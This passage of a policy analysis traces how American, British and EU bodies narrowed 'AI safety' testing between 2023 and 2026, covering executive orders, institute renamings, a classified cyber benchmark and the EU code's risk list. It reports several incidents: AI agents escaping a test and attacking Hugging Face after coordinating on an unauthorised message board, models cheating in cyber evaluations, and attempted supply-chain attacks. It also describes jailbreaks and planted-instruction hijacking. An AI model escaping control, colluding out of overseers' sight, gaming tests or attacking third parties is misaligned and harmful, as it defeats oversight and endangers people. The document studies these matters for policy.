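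In November 2024 the institute reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers looked at biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) defeated the safeguards in most of the American tests. In December the institute reported on OpenAI's o1, covering the same subjects except safeguards. o1 solved 45% of 40 cyber challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

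Both reports appeared after the companies had released the models. The testers called their findings preliminary and set no pass mark, so the 45% result can't be read as a pass or a fail. The institute had a broad mandate and little money, and its published tests covered roughly the harms that Yudkowsky and Albergotti wanted the term "AI safety" to stay focused on. Neither report covered bias, privacy or jobs, so supporters of a broad definition could fairly complain that the broad mandate had produced no tests of these models for those concerns.

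### "Safety" leaves the name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report red-teaming results. The institute remained, but in March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had issued new instructions to the institute's research partners, a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST had previously asked them for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had encouraged work on discrimination by models based on race, gender, age or wealth. It deleted all three terms and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". NIST says the consortium now focuses on AI innovation and adoption.

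In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list kept biology but did not mention bias, privacy or loss of control, although "such as" leaves some room for other risks.

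Lutnick also gave CAISI work that had little to do with preventing accidents or misuse. It was to compare American and foreign progress in AI and to examine models from "adversary" countries for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence".

In September 2025, CAISI published the first large product of that work, a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It covered general skills, cost, security and censorship. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted for them to encounter. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many statements that CAISI classed as misleading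 Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking and jailbreak results are useful under any definition of safety. The last result, on political slant, is odder because the institute had just stopped asking its partners to work on fairness. NIST says CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

CAISI also kept testing American models, but the public learned little about the results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026 like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The government web page with the details later disappeared. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story, found no explanation for the deletion.

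In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a campaign that Hendrix traces in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still names the same three risks. The centre's independence may matter more than its name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

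### From discrimination to "ideological bias"

Under Biden, bias in AI mainly meant discrimination, such as a system that wrongly turns down more applicants from one group than from another. Trump's administration still used the word, but for a different harm.

In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Much algorithmic bias is of this kind, since few developers intend to discriminate. The same month, the budget office replaced its 2024 guidance. The new version still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to consider its effects on civil rights, but drops the separate requirement to look for and correct algorithmic discrimination.

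On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House describes the order's purpose as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order opens with complaints that apparently refer to the Gemini pictures Albergotti had written about the year before.

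The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

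The budget office's December 2025 guidance mostly requires vendors to supply documents: an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, and instructions for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. But the guidance doesn't name a test that every vendor must run or a score that counts as neutral.

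A tester could measure some of this, for instance by asking a model for the best case for and against the same policy and comparing the answers. Without an agreed test, the purchasing agency has to judge neutrality for itself, which gives officials a lot of discretion. Under the July order, the agency can end the contract of a vendor that doesn't fix a breach, and charge the vendor for removing the model. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand particular political content as a condition of releasing a model, though it offers no example.

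### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was largely a response to that announcement. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government networks and other important systems. Its third section contains the classified cyber test.

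Within 60 days, several agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects national security systems, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get a model before the public does. The order explicitly rules out using any of these measures to create a mandatory licence.

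The threshold in Trump's order determines which models the government would like to examine, but the order doesn't set any result that should stop a release. Biden's order also had a threshold for coverage, but it was a published amount of computing power, so developers could tell whether a model was covered, and any model above it was covered regardless of its dangers. Trump's threshold is more closely tied to harm because it depends on what a model can do. But as the order is worded, a model that was very good at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

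Developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and the public gets no chance to comment on those criteria, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Developers also cannot opt out of being assessed. The NSA can benchmark any model it can obtain, and the order requires it to share its assessments only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The article quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

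The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning the protection of AI from threats such as cyberattacks. That description fits the order's provisions on defending networks better than its benchmark, which measures the damage a model could help cause to others. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, so by her definition the NSA is running a safety test.

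### Penalties before the test existed

Without waiting for the benchmark, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The department had never before used that law to control access to an AI model. Within 90 minutes, public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was suspended worldwide. The department first let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. This account comes from *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's text.

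Next, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. It launched the model publicly on 9 July, after officials approved. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later that month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Critics on the left and right agreed that this amounted to compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says that a supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of preapproval. An open licensing scheme would have been hard to defend in court, since Just Security argues that Trump would have needed either an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The James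 Madison Institute would have preferred to expand the voluntary tests at CAISI, and warns that any regulatory choke point eventually becomes a tool of political power.

The government used a different law to impose its harshest known sanction on an AI model seven weeks before the benchmark was due. Officials therefore can't have based their decision on a failing score from a finished version of that test.

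### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. The next day it briefed companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It had no plans to show the text to anyone outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The NSA wants access to "all" models, but in late August its deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

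On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. Days later, the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in response to its request. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* that the administration had still not released it.

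Nothing public shows that the framework covers biology or loss of control. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive hacking ability. An article on the AI Now Institute's website adds that, based on leaks, the framework doesn't seem to address many core safety concerns.

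Leaving out loss of control would be a serious gap even for someone who cares only about hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A benchmark of cyber capabilities can show that a model is able to do this, but finding out whether it will do it unasked requires a test of how it behaves when it has the opportunity. Protect Democracy complains that independent evaluators can't know whether the government's review includes such a test.

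### Was the narrow test worth the trade?

At least on paper, the June order covers more of the five steps from definition to test than the earlier federal rules for companies did.

| | Red-teaming reports, 2023 | Ideological neutrality, 2025 | Cyber benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risk | Biology, cyber, influence, self-copying | Partisan judgments built into models | Advanced cyber capabilities |
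| Named test | None at first | None required of all vendors | Classified benchmark |
| Pass mark | None | None | None known; a secret threshold for coverage |
| Consequence | None for a bad result | Loss of contract, removal costs | None in the order; export controls in practice |
| Outside check | Government receives results | Purchasing agency | NSA |

Supporters of a narrow definition can cite the last column, where the government picked one harm and gave a capable agency 60 days to build a test for it. But the definition had been narrow since early 2025, and no such test followed for more than a year, until after Mythos, when officials had a specific model to worry about. A government with a broad definition might well have reacted the same way, since Biden's broad order had also singled out cyber and biology.

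The opposite complaint, that harms off the list lost their federal tester, is hard to support for bias in frontier models, because the institute had published no tests for it. The requirement that agencies look for discrimination in their own systems did disappear, as did the request for research on fairness. Some of the severe risks also lost coverage. Biden's order had required developers to report what they knew about biological weapons and self-copying models, and Trump's 2026 order restored none of that. CAISI still has biology in its mandate, but developers take part voluntarily. This fits poorly with the dilution argument, which predicts that dropping bias should strengthen the tests for the worst harms. Hacking got a new test, but there is little public sign of a similar gain for biology or loss of control.

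In 2024, Albergotti reported a fear that a fight over bias would discredit all safety work. That fight came, over "woke AI", but the institute's work on weapons and hacking continued afterward. Being grouped with contested subjects may still have done some harm, since Trump ended the reporting duty for severe risks when he revoked Biden's order.

Secrecy is the larger problem with the benchmark. There are decent reasons to classify the questions, since developers could train their models to do badly on a published test and attackers could learn what the NSA fears. Those reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret or having the NSA check its own work, and Protect Democracy isn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which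 models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would make the review slower and more expensive, but it would let someone outside the NSA check whether the test works.

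## Britain: from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with a definition of AI safety about as broad as Biden's. In February 2025, ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute tested models before and after the change, so its published work is fairly good evidence of how a narrower definition affects testing.

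### A broad definition and a narrow summit

While preparing to host an international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government described AI safety in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. The government has never withdrawn this definition, and *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, still gives it as the official interpretation.

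The summit itself was much narrower. The government limited it mainly to misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and to loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies, to avoid duplicating their work.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, made a similar choice. They agreed that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention and called all such issues "critically important". They then described "particular safety risks" from frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and limited their agenda for cooperation to frontier risks.

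### The first tests

The institute's original plan included testing for bias. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included privacy harms, biased outputs, discrimination and manipulation. Under the plan, the institute would describe what a model could do, but it would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

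By February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and a shorter list of topics, which no longer included bias and privacy. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it limited its misuse tests to chemistry, biology and hacking. Its work on society would cover how talking to models affects people and what people use them for.

Yet the same paper describes a good test for bias, which the institute built as a demonstration for the summit. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The institute planned to follow this with studies of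 how models affect people's psychology and beliefs.

The institute published its first full set of results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It tested five unnamed models that were already public:

- On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience.
- The best models solved over half of 83 hacking challenges written for high-school students, but struggled with university-level ones.
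- Two models, working as agents, completed 20–40% of software and similar tasks that would take a human expert under an hour. They completed none of the longer ones.
- Under simple attacks by the institute's staff, the four models tested for safeguards complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

None of these tests measured bias or privacy. In October 2024, the institute explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it chose risks with the greatest potential for harm, where government had special expertise and nobody else was doing the work. These are sensible reasons, much the same as those people give for defining AI safety narrowly, but the institute was already applying them under a broad definition.

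### "Security" replaces "safety"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

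The government defined AI security in 2023 as protecting AI systems from attack, but "security" in the institute's new name evidently means national security and protection from crime.

Loss of control also stayed in scope, even though it can happen without an attacker. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from.

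Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In his letter, Kyle pointed to work on bias elsewhere in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* accepted that national security was an essential duty but objected that bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the institute's scope. The critic also worried about AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them risky in military use.

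Kyle and Hogarth were mostly right about what the institute had been testing, but their answer on bias is weaker. Supporting people who develop remedies for discrimination is different from testing the newest models for it, and Kyle didn't name anyone in his letter who would do that testing.

### Whether the tests changed

The institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, makes a rough comparison possible. This table combines its posts with the institute's early reports.

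| Harm | In the 2023 plan? | Published work before the renaming | Published work after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Expert-written questions | Tests of safeguards on biological models |
| Hacking | Yes | Short challenges | Simulated attacks with many steps |
| Loss of control | Yes | Agent tasks | Self-copying, sabotage and escape from test environments |
| Persuasion | Yes | Plans for studies of manipulation | Large experiments |
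| Privacy | Yes | No test | A joint test of agents leaking sensitive information |
| Bias | Yes | Career-advice demonstration | No test |

The institute's published tests stopped covering bias well before its remit did. Its blog lists 23 posts between the career-advice paper and the renaming, and none has bias in its title or summary. Privacy, by contrast, was tested after the renaming. In July 2025, five months later, Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information as well as for fraud and cybersecurity.

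In December 2025, the institute collected two years of its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report describes its subjects as "critical to national security and public safety", but it also covers people's use of AI for emotional support, a topic from the old programme on society. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get round them in every system.

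The institute greatly expanded its hacking tests in 2026, moving from puzzles to simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish in the institute's tests. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The institute faced loss of control as a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It also ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute would have had little reason to run these simulations if it had taken "security" to mean only protection from human attackers.

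The institute's severe-risk tests became deeper after bias left its remit. Two other changes explain this more convincingly than the new name does: the institute had grown from about two dozen researchers to over 100 technical staff, and models had become far better at hacking. People who worry about dilution could point to the timing, but the institute had devoted so little effort to bias that dropping it can't have freed many people.

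### Persuasion survived

The institute's work on persuasion is the best evidence that a societal harm could stay on its programme. In 2023 the government listed persuasion both among the capabilities that could help malicious actors and among AI's effects on society. Researchers from the institute and several universities have since published two unusually large sets of experiments on it.

The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December after a July preprint. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no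 persuasive conversation.

Giving models personal information added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Extra training for persuasion also made models more persuasive, and in some cases let a small open model match a much larger commercial one. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

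The institute chooses what to test partly by how much computing power went into training. The small model's result complicates that approach, because a campaign that wanted a persuasive chatbot wouldn't necessarily need a frontier model.

The second set compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

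| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it no longer outperformed them. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

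These studies are a limited guide to elections because participants were paid to take part, and outside an experiment most people can close the chat. Still, the donation result measures more than questionnaire answers, and the experiment with shorter messages suggests a possible safeguard that a company could test. The institute has no pass mark, and nobody is required to act on a finding such as AI beating champion debaters by 4.6 points.

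Persuasion probably survived more because officials could describe it as a threat to the country than because it is easy to measure. The career-advice test also gave a clear number, at far lower cost. But Kyle wanted to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and political manipulation fits that description much more easily than unequal career advice does.

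### The international network drops the word too

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) committed them to understanding the risks of advanced AI and reducing harm. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It doesn't explain why they dropped "safety", but the British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names, which may have made the network's old name awkward.

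The network's new name describes a method but not its purpose. A network devoted to safety would have had a harder time leaving open whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning explanations of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. In February 2026, the members still hadn't settled this, and the British institute listed it among the network's unresolved questions in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

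The network finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have a computer program, often another language model, grade the answers. Its main requests are practical:

- Decide what the test should measure, and why, before running it.
- Don't adjust prompts using the questions that will produce the final score. As a starting point, keep 20–30% of the questions for that score alone.
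- Compare the automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers.
- Report uncertainty, keep full records, and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or recognised the test.

Following this advice would make many published scores more trustworthy. But the document doesn't list harms or set pass marks, and it leaves the interpretation of results for later. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks. Most of the British institute's hardest work on severe risks falls into those categories.

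The network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever is "readily machine-scoreable", even when they care about something else. This affects both broad and narrow programmes. An evaluator worried about biological weapons can end up with a set of biology questions, and one worried about discrimination with a multiple-choice quiz on stereotypes.

### Access by permission

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. When it was founded, it relied on leading companies' pledges to give its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. As of October 2026, according to Rough, the government had not introduced that legislation. It had gained powers to make rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had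 not used them.

The institute can download and test open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without permission. To test an unreleased closed model, it needs the developer's cooperation, whether it is testing for bias or for help with biological weapons. Leading American companies have cooperated so far, letting the institute test several of their models before release. A company that expected a bad result would have more reason to refuse, and the institute could not compel it to cooperate.

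## The European Union: fundamental rights in the law, four main risks in the code

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Yet the document that explains how to test the most advanced models names only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For the first four months of drafting, the list also included large-scale discrimination.

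### One law, two testing tracks

The Act regulates some AI systems according to what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so its maker must assess it before selling it. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, describes the main duties. Under Article 9, the maker must manage the system's risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Under Article 10, it must check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Public authorities and some private companies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

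Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which developers train for no single use. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must red-team and otherwise evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

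Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities can exclude many of these harms.

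The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out about which risks to test for and how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to evaluate its models and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Four versions of the list

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote four versions of the code. The table shows what each version said about the risks that signatories had to assess.

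| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
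| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For "potential consideration" | An example in the search for other risks |
| Privacy | Optional | Developers must consider it | For "potential consideration" | An example in the search for other risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six compulsory risks with very little detail about any of them. Its entry on discrimination was one line about illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The drafters asked for advice on which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

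In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated AI research into loss of oversight, which left five risks. It also gave examples of discrimination, such as the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and illegal patterns that spread from one model to the many products built on it. It excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression from this category.

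In the second draft, the drafters also explained why they chose these risks. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether major international documents recognised a risk, whether a developer could assess it by examining the model, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination stayed on the list under those criteria, so the drafters evidently thought a developer could test for it.

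On 11 March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list to four risks. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws would deal with them better, naming the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and two laws on large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

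The drafters made the change because of how they read the law, not because of which risks were easier to measure. They removed a risk that researchers could already test with large public question sets on bias, and kept one with few existing tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) later found no questions on evading human oversight or self-replication in six widely used benchmarks.

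The final version of the code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final code kept the same four risks.

### The dispute over "specific"

The drafters' reading follows the wording of the Act fairly closely. Hiring software could already discriminate before anyone built a frontier model, so discrimination isn't obviously specific to the most advanced capabilities. Help with designing a pathogen fits that wording better, because weaker models can't provide much.

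CDT argues that this reading adds a condition that defeats the law's purpose. Under this reading, a model must be powerful enough to count as systemic, and each risk must also come from whatever makes that model more powerful than others. But a model that thousands of companies build on can spread an ordinary bias much further than a single hiring program could. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach as well as capability, and one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

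CDT also offers evidence that some bias grows with capability. It cites research in which larger models handled African American English better but could also show more bias against its speakers. This is a counterexample to the idea that bias is unrelated to frontier capabilities, but it doesn't show that the bias is specific to frontier models, since smaller models had it too.

Manipulation has a similar problem, yet it stayed on the list. In the British persuasion experiments, first published in July 2025, a small open model sometimes matched a much larger one. If a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, that result counts against including manipulation. The drafters couldn't have known about it in March, but it suggests that the test of whether a risk is "specific" is less reliable than they had hoped.

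Other critics cared less about the legal wording than about which risks developers had to assess. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, complained that assessing risks to rights had become optional, although developers still had to assess a risk outside the four main ones if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, objected to the treatment of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Discrimination had indeed been dropped from the compulsory risks. The two kinds of abusive images had never been among them, though in December the drafters had at least told developers to consider them.

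Some of these groups had disliked the longer list as well. CDT (2024) had complained that the first draft, which did list discrimination, favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to rights already supported by evidence. Hugging Face, an AI company, also criticised the selected risks in its comments on the third draft (*EU AI Act*). It hoped that regular updates would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

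### The case for a short list

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting defended a narrow scope. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and worried that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to state clearly that it would enforce the chapter's duties only for risks specific to frontier AI. They also thought the safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should grow to 100 staff.

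These are reasonable concerns about capacity. A small regulator can read a few detailed reports on a few dangerous models, but it would struggle with hundreds of models and a dozen risks for each. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, made a similar point about companies, warning that complex or excessive provisions would use up "finite risk management resources". The submission applied this dilution argument to the draft's requirements in general.

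If dilution had been the problem, removing discrimination should have allowed firmer rules on the remaining four risks. The third draft contains some evidence of this. It strengthened the requirement for outside assessment, as CDT acknowledged, and described each risk more fully. But it also loosened several of the rules for the worst risks. The drafters dropped the fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations and no longer required companies to define levels of risk on a common scale. The earlier requirement to publish redacted versions of safety reports now applied only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The drafters attributed these changes to feedback, practicality and the wording of the Act.

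### Would other laws cover discrimination?

The drafters also argued that other laws would handle the risks they had removed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared regulating general-purpose models themselves to regulating car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard instead of certifying each vehicle built around them. The analogy works well for a fault that would appear in every car with the same engine. Whether discrimination is such a fault depends partly on the product, since a biased model does different damage in a hiring program and in a recipe app.

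The rules leave gaps when a company sells a hiring program built on someone else's model. CDT reads Article 10 as covering the model's training data only if the same company makes both the model and the program. Article 9 covers only risks that the seller can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information, so CDT argues that it doesn't cover bias inside the purchased model. The seller may not even know about the bias, because the third draft of the code required the model's developer to document how it looked for biased data but not to tell the companies building on the model.

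CDT probably overstates how helpless the seller is. A seller can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, compare the scores, and switch to another model if the results show bias. This test may catch more real discrimination than a general test of the model, because it measures the decision that affects people. Still, hundreds of sellers would each have to find the same fault, and the model's developer, the only company able to fix it at the source, would have no clear duty to look for it.

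The other laws on the drafters' list help less. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. The GDPR can apply to AI models, but European data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. Many products built on general-purpose models aren't high-risk under the AI Act, so its rules on bias don't apply to them.

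### What developers must do about a named risk

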